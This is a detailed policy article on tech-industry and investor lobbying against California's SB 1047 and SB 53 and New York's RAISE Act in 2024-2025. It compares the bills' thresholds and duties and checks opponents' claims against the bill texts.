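# Tech industry lobbying against state frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2025

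## What the three bills required and who opposed them

In 2024 and 2025, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, while Congress had passed no such law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Much of the technology industry resisted, and venture capital firms, trade associations (lobbying groups funded by their member companies) and some AI developers fought one or more of the bills. The debate was largely about who counts as a developer and what a developer owes the public when someone else uses its model to do harm.

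### Who the bills covered

With small exceptions, all three bills cover a model only if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total, each of them a single arithmetic step. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real training runs use only part of the theoretical capacity and so take longer.

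No known model had reached the 10^26 FLOP threshold by mid-2024. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that amount. They did not treat the threshold as a measure of danger, writing that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause a catastrophe and that models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The reason for counting operations is mostly practical, since a developer can estimate the count before training begins. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs state officials to consider that kind of predictability whenever they recommend a new definition.

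The bills then differ in which developers they cover. Under SB 1047, the computing power used to train a model also had to cost more than $100 million at market prices. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), kept that requirement and covered only companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. SB 53 has no minimum training cost and bases developers' obligations on their revenue. A startup with ample funding but little revenue could therefore have faced all the requirements of SB 1047 or RAISE but only the lighter ones in SB 53.

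| | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative sponsor | Senator Scott Wiener | Senator Scott Wiener | Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes |
| Who was covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 FLOP costing over $100 million, or made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing over $10 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $100 million of total spending on frontier models, meaning models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, or distilled from one for over $5 million |
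| Main duties | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm; yearly outside audit; incident reports within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protections | Publish a safety protocol; keep test records; no deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm; incident reports within 72 hours |
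| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |

In the table, fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on new data, and distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one of similar ability. RAISE's $5 million threshold for distilled models applied only to companies that also met the test of $100 million in total spending, so a startup that had only distilled one model for $6 million was outside the bill.

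### What a covered developer had to do

The largest difference between the bills is that only two of the three, SB 1047 and RAISE, prohibited the release of dangerous models. SB 1047 barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own conduct under limited human oversight. RAISE had a similar ban, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

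SB 53 has no such ban. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must address ten listed topics, including cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but the company decides what to promise under each, and a weak promise is not a violation if the company honestly keeps it. California's attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its promises, failing to file or report, or misleading the public.

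SB 1047 also regulated companies' operations more closely than the other two bills. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the means to shut it down. This requirement would have applied only to models and copies that the developer controlled, though critics often described it as a switch built into every downloaded copy. Each year the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

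SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% and 30% of a model's compute cost, while RAISE set fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. These caps are equal at the low end, for a model that cost $100 million in compute, but for a $1 billion training run SB 1047 would have allowed penalties ten times as large. However, its civil penalty for developers' safety violations applied only where a violation had caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The other two bills also penalized paperwork failures. SB 53's penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller company with a frontier model has to publish and report but does not face the $1 million penalty if it fails to.

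Another issue was developer liability, the legal responsibility of a model's maker for harm, including harm by people who use or modify the model. SB 1047 covered harms that a model "materially enabled", and the attorney general could seek damages as well as penalties. In the June 2024 version, the original developer was responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone else had spent 3 × 10^25 FLOP on it, nearly a third of the compute that brings a model under the bill. The committee's staff favoured the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every copy below that threshold, because very little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Their analysis cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), 65 million times the roughly 200,000 tokens, or 50 to 100 examples, that OpenAI said begin to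 alter a model. The August text required "reasonable care" instead of a guarantee but kept the 3 × 10^25 threshold.

RAISE dealt more directly with harm caused by another person. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Private citizens also had no right to sue under the bill. SB 53 doesn't address harm caused by others. Its civil penalties depend on what a company publishes and reports and whether it follows its own framework, not on the harm itself.

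In its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection incorrectly says that RAISE includes whistleblower protections and a $10,000 penalty for violating them. The footnote cites an earlier version of the New York bill, and the version the legislature passed has neither provision.

### Five opponents outside the laboratories

Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Chamber of Progress, TechNet and NetChoice do not train frontier models. The bills affected them indirectly, through companies that they own shares in or that fund their work.

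Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm, which profits when the young companies it invests in grow. It calls startups "Little Tech" and says their interests differ from those of the largest technology companies. The firm had invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which would have been covered directly once they trained past the threshold. Most of its portfolio companies would not have been, because they built products on other companies' models and did no training on that scale. The risk to them was indirect. Many startups rely on models whose weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) are free to download, and a developer worried about liability for modified copies might stop releasing the weights for free.

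Y Combinator is an accelerator that invests a modest sum in very young companies in exchange for a share and coaches them for a few months. Companies at that stage do not spend $100 million on computing, so it is hard to see how any of the three bills could have applied to one. Y Combinator faced the same indirect exposure, plus the possibility that the thresholds would fall later. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor.

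The other three are trade associations, and their ties to companies covered by the bills are easier to see. TechNet lobbies in state capitals and Washington for technology firms that include Google and Meta. NetChoice, whose members also include Google and Meta, is best known for suing states over internet laws. Chamber of Progress describes itself as centre-left and takes money from corporate partners including Google and Amazon, but says they have no vote or veto over its positions. Under the bills, the big AI companies behind these groups directly faced audits, incident reports, penalties and, under SB 1047 and RAISE, the chance that a state would block a release.

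Chamber of Progress told the committee that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players", even though some of those players were funding the group's work. The argument may still be right, since fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms, but the bill's $100 million floor excluded nearly all of them.

By June 2024, 19 organisations had registered with the committee as opponents of SB 1047, and two more opposed it unless amended. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations, and TechNet and Chamber of Progress were also on the list. So were groups outside the AI industry, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. No AI developer was listed, and neither were a16z, Y Combinator or NetChoice. Their absence shows only that they had not registered with this committee; a16z and Y Combinator did much of their campaigning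 through letters and the press. In September 2025, the list for SB 53 was shorter, with five opponents, including Chamber of Progress, and four organisations that opposed it unless amended, including TechNet.

### AI developers and academic critics

The companies that train frontier models took different positions on the bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes to it, then backed SB 53 outright in a letter that said the new bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". In the letter, Anthropic also criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the earlier effort and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed practices similar to those SB 53 would require. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for RAISE after Hochul signed it. A company's own statements are an incomplete guide to its position, because it can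 stay quiet or sound friendly while an association it funds opposes the bill.

Academic critics of SB 1047 had other reasons, and most had no product to protect. They included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, and researchers at the University of California and Caltech who wrote open letters against the bill. Among winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed it. After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked Li and two others to lead an expert group on frontier models, and SB 53 drew on the group's report.

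### The organised supporters

Outside groups also lobbied for the bills. In California, an outside group that promotes a bill and works for its passage is called a sponsor. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks; Encode Justice (later Encode), which began as a youth organisation; and Economic Security California, an economic policy advocacy group. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety, and the other two groups remained sponsors.

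The registered supporters of SB 1047 included the state council of the Service Employees International Union, AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research, several startups, and two venture firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, so investors were divided too. Additional supporters of SB 53 included the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and the University of California.

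### Where a bill can be changed or stopped

Committee amendments can strengthen or weaken a bill. The version of SB 1047 that reached the Assembly let a developer avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could test a model that did not yet exist. Committee staff agreed and proposed deleting the exemption, which left every covered developer with the full duties. The same package of amendments made outside audits compulsory. Nearly all the changes to SB 53, by contrast, weakened it. After the bill cleared the committee 10–0, its author narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

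Opponents had little success in floor votes. SB 1047 first passed the Senate 32–1, then the Assembly 48–16, and the Senate approved the amended bill 30–9. SB 53 first passed the Senate 37–0. Opponents have a better chance with a governor, who can veto a bill alone. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so in more than forty years.

New York's governor can also negotiate changes to a bill through a chapter amendment. The governor and legislative leaders agree on the changes when the governor signs the bill, and the legislature later passes them as a second bill. The bargaining takes place in private, after the public votes, and under threat of a veto. For RAISE, it could run from June to the end of December. The changes can be extensive. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)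 Act*, repeals the article that Hochul had signed and replaces it with a new one.

Congress can still override a state law after it is signed, which lawyers call preemption, and both California texts include a clause that gives way to federal law. When SB 53 became law, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that it could serve as a template for other states if Congress did not preempt such rules first. The slowest route for opponents is to try to defeat a bill's sponsor at the next election. They can do this through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In November 2025, a group backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named Bores as its first target.

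## The campaign against California's SB 1047 in 2024

Business groups opposed SB 1047 from the start. On 26 March 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. In an April letter for Chamber of Progress, O'Boyle (2024) praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster but opposed the rest. The letters had little effect in the Senate, which passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May (Tech Policy Press).

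The vote prompted investors to join the campaign. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview a16z published on its website on 19 June, general partner Anjney Midha said the bill had caught founders by surprise and asked people to phone their Assembly members before the August vote. He also wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and a law that targeted people who misuse models. No amendment could have met that demand, because the bill's purpose was to regulate developers.

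Chamber of Progress launched an online petition the same week, and Y Combinator wrote to the chairs of two Assembly committees, according to the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). "Roughly 140" startups signed Y Combinator's letter according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, or over 140 according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

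Senator Wiener answered both firms on 1 July. He called several of their claims false and complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had approached Y Combinator in 2023. In a 14-page letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) replied point by point. Most of the argument was about five claims. Whether each was true depends partly on the date, because the bill was amended ten times between 20 March and 22 August, according to the enrolled text from the California Legislature.

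### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false, though the bill did contain a criminal penalty. The bill's 5 June text required a senior officer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Perjury is a deliberate lie under oath, so, as Wiener pointed out, it would not cover an officer who made an honest but wrong prediction or an engineer who signed nothing.

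In its August letter, a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct" and made a narrower and better argument. Officers would have had to swear to the size of the harms a model might cause and the chance that its safeguards would fail, which are both matters of judgement. Lawyers would probably have told them to list every conceivable risk, which would have made the certificates less informative. The essay *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* raises a similar worry that a developer could not easily tell what it was swearing to, because leading researchers disagree about how to protect a model from misuse.

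### New liability for startups

Wiener answered the second claim by saying that the $100 million floor excluded startups and that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. The floor did exclude nearly all startups. But the few companies the bill covered would have faced some new liability, because the attorney general could have sought large penalties and asked a court to shut a model down. As a16z noted, startups that had built products on that model would then have lost access to it.

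The firm also argued that the bill would cover startups directly, but its evidence for this was weak. It cited young companies that had raised well over $100 million, although coverage depended on the computing cost of a single model, not a company's funding. It also listed three existing models that it believed had exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and these three were trained from scratch.

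a16z read one part of the bill more accurately than Wiener did. He had written that only models costing over $100 million were covered, but that summer's version also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever the cost. Few startups could have done that much fine-tuning, which would have cost $30 million if 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million. The August amendments fixed the discrepancy by adding a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

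A startup that spent $5 million fine-tuning a covered model would have had none of a developer's duties. At the same price per FLOP, that money would have bought 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the compute threshold, and it was half the new spending minimum. An apparent drafting mistake makes the original developer's position less clear. In AGORA's copy of the final bill, a fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold counts as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition leaves out the cheap modifications that had worried the committee's staff.

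### Whether cheaper computing would widen the bill

Midha argued that as computing became cheaper and algorithms more efficient, the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". This was a good objection to the version that passed the Senate, which also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A better algorithm could therefore have brought a much cheaper model under the bill. But the Assembly's amendments of 5 June, two weeks before a16z published the interview, had already deleted the performance test and added the $100 million floor.

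After that, cheaper computing would have taken models out of the bill. A model had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds, so if the price of 10^26 FLOP fell from $100 million to $60 million, a model of that size would no longer have qualified. It would have needed about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million. The number of covered models could still have grown if companies spent more on each one, and a16z cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1 times a year. But any company added this way would have been spending more than $100 million on computing for one model.

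The interviewer had suggested that the bill would have regulated an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s as a national security threat, confusing a computer's speed with the total number of operations used in training. A machine performing a billion operations a second, roughly a G4's speed, would need about three billion years to reach 10^26 operations.

When the interviewer asked about the new $100 million floor, Midha replied that nobody had defined training cost, and questioned whether it included salaries, data, human feedback or earlier training runs. The bill's 5 June text had already settled most of this by counting only computing power, at average cloud prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer". However, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight groups including Chamber of Progress and NetChoice observed that large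 customers negotiate their own cloud prices, so an average is hard to establish. This uncertainty would have been a real problem for a developer spending about $100 million, but not for a startup spending $5 million.

### Open-source release

Y Combinator warned of a de facto ban on open-source AI, here meaning models with freely downloadable weights. The fear came mostly from the bill's shutdown requirement, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The wording that passed the Senate justified the worry because it referred to copies held by "a person" without saying which person. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the June amendments exempted models released under standard open licences. The legislature rewrote the definition again later that month.

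The new definition of a shutdown was still slightly ambiguous in July, when Wiener said the bill was now "crystal clear". The definition limited the shutdown of derivatives to those the developer controlled but, as a16z pointed out, put no such limit on "a covered model" itself. The likelier reading still protected people who had downloaded a model, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The legislature added the missing limit in August, and from then on the claim that SB 1047 required a shutdown switch in every downloaded copy was false.

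The rest of the open-source argument is stronger. Anyone with a model's weights can train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The final bill would still have required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. That might have ruled out open release of a model that became dangerous after a little fine-tuning. Supporters could answer that such a model should not be released, and the bill would have allowed open release where the risk was not unreasonable.

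Meta had a direct interest in how the bill would affect open models because it released the weights of its Llama models for free. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. In 2024 his warning was still a forecast about future models.

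### Leaving California

Opponents said companies would escape the bill by leaving California. Wiener answered that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. The bill's text favored a16z's position, since it did not include the phrase "doing business in California" and defined a developer only as someone who trains a model. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so the reach of SB 1047 would have been a matter for litigation. Still, a company selling to Californians could not have counted on escaping the bill by moving its offices. a16z also argued that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. Lawyers often make alternative arguments like these, but if the bill burdened companies nationwide, they would have had little reason to move to Texas.

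a16z cited the relocation of Tesla's headquarters and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023 as evidence of an exodus. Neither had anything to do with AI safety rules. Four days later, the investors' own trade association, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), reported that more than 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion so far that year. Apple and Meta's decision to withhold some AI products from the European Union was a better precedent. It suggests that companies may keep a product out of a strictly regulated market, which is different from moving their staff.

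Opponents also made the same fiscal argument. In an extract printed in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), Y Combinator warned that "even a marginal shift of AI startups to other states" could harm the state's finances, given the budget deficit and California's reliance on capital gains tax. NVCA cited the same two reasons in its letter of 6 August, which referred to "even a slight migration". Neither letter included an estimate of how many companies would leave.

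### How opponents cited one another

In August the campaign gained support from people with more public authority than venture capitalists. Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she and seven other Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi then cited Li and the members in a statement calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members in a letter on 21 August.

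In *Lies and deception*, Lovely charged that a16z had started false claims that others then "laundered" into accepted fact. One example was the members' statement that the bill required companies to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. A representative of one of the bill's sponsors replied that the guidance existed and that the bill did not make it compulsory. The 5 June text had required developers to "implement all covered guidance", including NIST's, but the legislature removed that requirement later in June, so the second part of the reply was correct by August.

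Several other errors also came from relying on outdated versions of the bill. NVCA's letter criticized a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities, wording that the legislature had replaced two months earlier. The Chamber of Commerce's letters of August and September both quoted a duty on cloud providers to ask whether customers meant to "deploy" a covered model, though the wording had by then changed to "train". Midha's claim that developers had to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for harm was a different kind of error, because no version in June required this. The text of 5 June stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty.

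The chain of citations made the opposition look broader and better informed than its evidence justified, but it is less clear that a16z was the origin. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill for its 18 June hearing, the day before a16z published its interview. Its analysis quoted the Chamber of Commerce's version of the shutdown objection and described open-source developers as already alarmed.

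Lovely documents that the firm had invested in Li's startup, which her op-ed did not disclose, and had hired one of Newsom's close advisers as a lobbyist. Neither fact proves that Li or Newsom acted on the firm's behalf. Lovely also accepts that some critics, including the writers Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, argued in good faith. Democrats on the House Science Committee also made a serious case, arguing in a letter to the Assembly's Speaker that open models give small firms a way into the market.

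### The August amendments and the last letters

On 15 August Wiener announced a set of amendments, which appeared in the bill four days later. Several came from Anthropic, which had written in July asking him to abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division and limit the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred, among other specific changes. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain.

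OpenAI took the opposite position the same day. It argued that Congress should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Senator Wiener's office, 2024). His description was fair, since OpenAI was objecting to any state law on the subject and didn't need to criticize particular clauses to do so.

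| Objection | Change in August | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Officers could face perjury charges | Perjury penalty removed; a senior officer still signs a yearly statement | Not given as a reason |
| The Frontier Model Division would have too much power | Division removed; an existing agency writes the rules, with a nine-member board approving them | Not given as a reason |
| "Reasonable assurance" is too demanding | Replaced by "reasonable care" | Not given as a reason |
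| Fine-tuning could bring in startups | $10 million minimum added | Not given as a reason |
| Shutdown could reach downloaded copies | Limited to models the developer controls | Not given as a reason |
| Developers answer for other people's misuse | Duty kept in weaker form | Not given as a reason |
| Size and cost are poor measures of risk | No change | A main reason |
| Only Washington should regulate frontier models | No change | Rejected |

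The trade associations did not change their position. The coalition acknowledged in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) of 23 August that the perjury penalty had been removed, but told members that no amendment could repair the bill. It compared SB 1047 to a law making an engine manufacturer "automatically liable" for any dangerous car built with its engine. This was wrong about the final text, which would have given a defence to a developer who had taken reasonable care, although the coalition was right that another person's misuse could still have led to a case against the developer.

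The R Street letter of 27 August, sent the day before the Assembly's final vote, credited the bill's supporters with good faith but asked for a veto because the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. It called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical". No one had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, but a preventive law is meant to take effect before anyone does.

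After both houses had passed the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent a veto request on behalf of 14 organisations, including TechNet and NVCA, on 6 September. The letter again quoted Pelosi, and discussed the fears about downstream startups at greater length than any cost to the large developers the bill covered. NVCA (2024) sent a separate request on 12 September.

### The veto

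Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public false confidence. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, writing that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047*, 2024).

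The first of these reasons closely matches the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the bill equated size with risk and was therefore both too broad and too narrow. Academic critics had made the same point, so the overlap does not show that the Chamber persuaded Newsom. He also did not accept the industry's whole case. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported, and said that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did not act.

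The governor's reasoning is also awkward for the investors who welcomed the veto, because a law based on risk instead of size could have reached the small companies that the $100 million floor was written to protect. Senator Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. In a statement from his office, Wiener said the veto left the companies building the technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

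## Opposition to SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025

Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, started small. In early 2025, it proposed protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and setting up a group to plan a public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to the bill before its April hearing.

Wiener expanded SB 53 after the experts Newsom had appointed following his veto published their final report in June. They favoured transparency, with a way to check what companies disclosed. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they advised that a state could require developers to report serious incidents, let users report them voluntarily, and protect whistleblowers who reveal dangerous but legal conduct. The experts also emphasised independent evaluation. By July Wiener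 had added requirements for published safety protocols, incident reports and, from 2030, outside audits.

Senator Scott Wiener left out of SB 53 the parts of SB 1047 that had caused the most trouble, including the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the attorney general's power to seek damages for harm. Most of the 2024 arguments about open models and other people's misuse therefore had little relevance to the new bill. In a letter of 24 September, Encode (2025) and its allies also made a new argument to Governor Newsom, reminding him that the bill was based on his own experts' recommendations.

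### What opponents wanted changed in SB 53

In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told legislators that no amendment could fix SB 1047. A year later the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) thanked Wiener for his recent amendments to SB 53 and asked for more.

The three associations wanted SB 53 to base its requirements on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They quoted the expert report, which cautioned against thresholds based on the developer because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. The passage weakens the case of supporters who said the bill followed the report. But the argument was odd coming from groups that had warned in 2024 about costs to startups, because dropping the $500 million revenue test would have put the heavier duties on smaller companies. The associations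 also wrongly wrote that the bill covered only companies above that threshold, when it placed lighter duties on smaller frontier developers.

The associations also objected to a "$1 million fine for a possible paperwork error," but $1 million was the maximum, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation, which the law Newsom signed does not provide. They called quarterly summaries of risks from internal use unnecessary, though a developer could set a different reasonable schedule. Their security concern had more substance, because the state would hold sensitive information about unreleased models and the bill's exemption from public-records requests would not stop a hacker.

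Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance, in *Senate Bill 53* (2025), opposed the bill outright. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, instead asked Newsom on 11 August to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and already worked with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it would have satisfied California under its own proposal without doing anything further. The final bill moved slightly in this direction by letting the state's emergency services office recognise federal rules and guidance on incident reporting, but only if they were at least as strict as California's.

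Opposition fell most among investors. Neither a16z nor Y Combinator appeared on the committee's list of opponents. In September a16z published an essay on the constitutional limits of state AI laws, but its main example from California was AB 1018, a separate bill on discrimination by automated systems. Y Combinator, which had rallied about 140 startups against SB 1047, appears to have taken no public position on SB 53.

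### Anthropic's endorsement and the September amendments

On 5 September Wiener narrowed the bill again. He cut the maximum penalty, dropped the audits, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. He also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers and auditors would not have them. Developers would now have to report several kinds of incident only if they caused actual harm. They would have to report stolen model weights, for example, only if the theft led to death or injury.

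The committee's staff wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, but it is unclear who asked for each change. San Francisco Public Press (2026) requested records of Wiener's contacts with the industry and got none, because California law lets legislators keep such correspondence private. The expert report alone cannot explain the final text, because dropping the audits moved the bill away from the report.

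Anthropic endorsed the bill the following week. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the bill balanced safety and progress (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). In its letter to legislators, Anthropic argued that competition could push developers to cut back their voluntary safety programmes unless a law held all of them to the same standard. The company also stood to gain, since it already did most of what the bill required and some rivals did less. It spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press.

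The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### The letters against RAISE

The RAISE Act kept the ban on releasing dangerous models, which Wiener had dropped, and faced a larger opposition campaign. On 12 May 2025, eight organisations, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), sent legislative leaders a joint letter, the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They objected to yearly outside audits and to fines based on a company's computing costs. The version that both houses passed on 12 June no longer required the audits and capped the fines at fixed amounts.

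The signatories also warned that the state might have to approve a model before its release. The June text had no approval step. The developer would judge the risk, and the attorney general could challenge that judgement in court. The signatories made a better point about Empire AI, a university computing project that the bill exempted. They asked why any models should be exempt if models are inherently dangerous. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, but removing it would have met the objection and left the rest of the bill intact.

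On 17 June, writing for NetChoice, Hedger (2025) asked Hochul to veto the bill in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*. He argued that it blamed developers for what criminals do, and compared developers to carmakers, who are not liable when a driver speeds. But RAISE's test covered only reasonably foreseeable misuse, which excluded the "unforeseen, creative misuses" that worried him. His complaint about vague wording was fairer. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable".

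CCIA (2025) also asked for a veto on 17 June, arguing that developers of open models cannot supervise all their users and would face lawsuits over harms they did not intend. Only the attorney general could have brought such a suit under RAISE. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, told legislators that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open models in New York. That claim was too broad, because RAISE barred only releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As with SB 1047, however, developers would have found that standard harder to meet if they released a model's weights for download.

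### The American Innovators Network

The most visible campaign came from the American Innovators Network, a new group launched in April 2025. Its named partners were a16z, Y Combinator and three technology companies, and it later added Scale AI, a large data-labelling company. Transformer describes the network as backed by a16z, but the partners have not said publicly how much each contributed. Through the network, Y Combinator took part in the fight against RAISE, though it stayed out of the one over SB 53.

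In June the network sent legislators a memo against RAISE and two other AI bills and planned to spend "north of six figures", according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). By October, Transformer had found lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and over $100,000 of digital advertising. Google had shown the network's ads about RAISE more than six million times. One contract paid for "grassroots mobilization", including running online petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI".

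Some of the American Innovators Network's claims were false. Its campaign page, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, said that RAISE added up a company's training costs over its whole life, so that "every startup will eventually be covered". Costs did add up over time, but only for frontier models, so a startup that built products on someone else's model would have stayed at zero however long it existed. The page also warned about distilled models that cost $5 million, but a company that made only such models would have needed about twenty of them to be covered.

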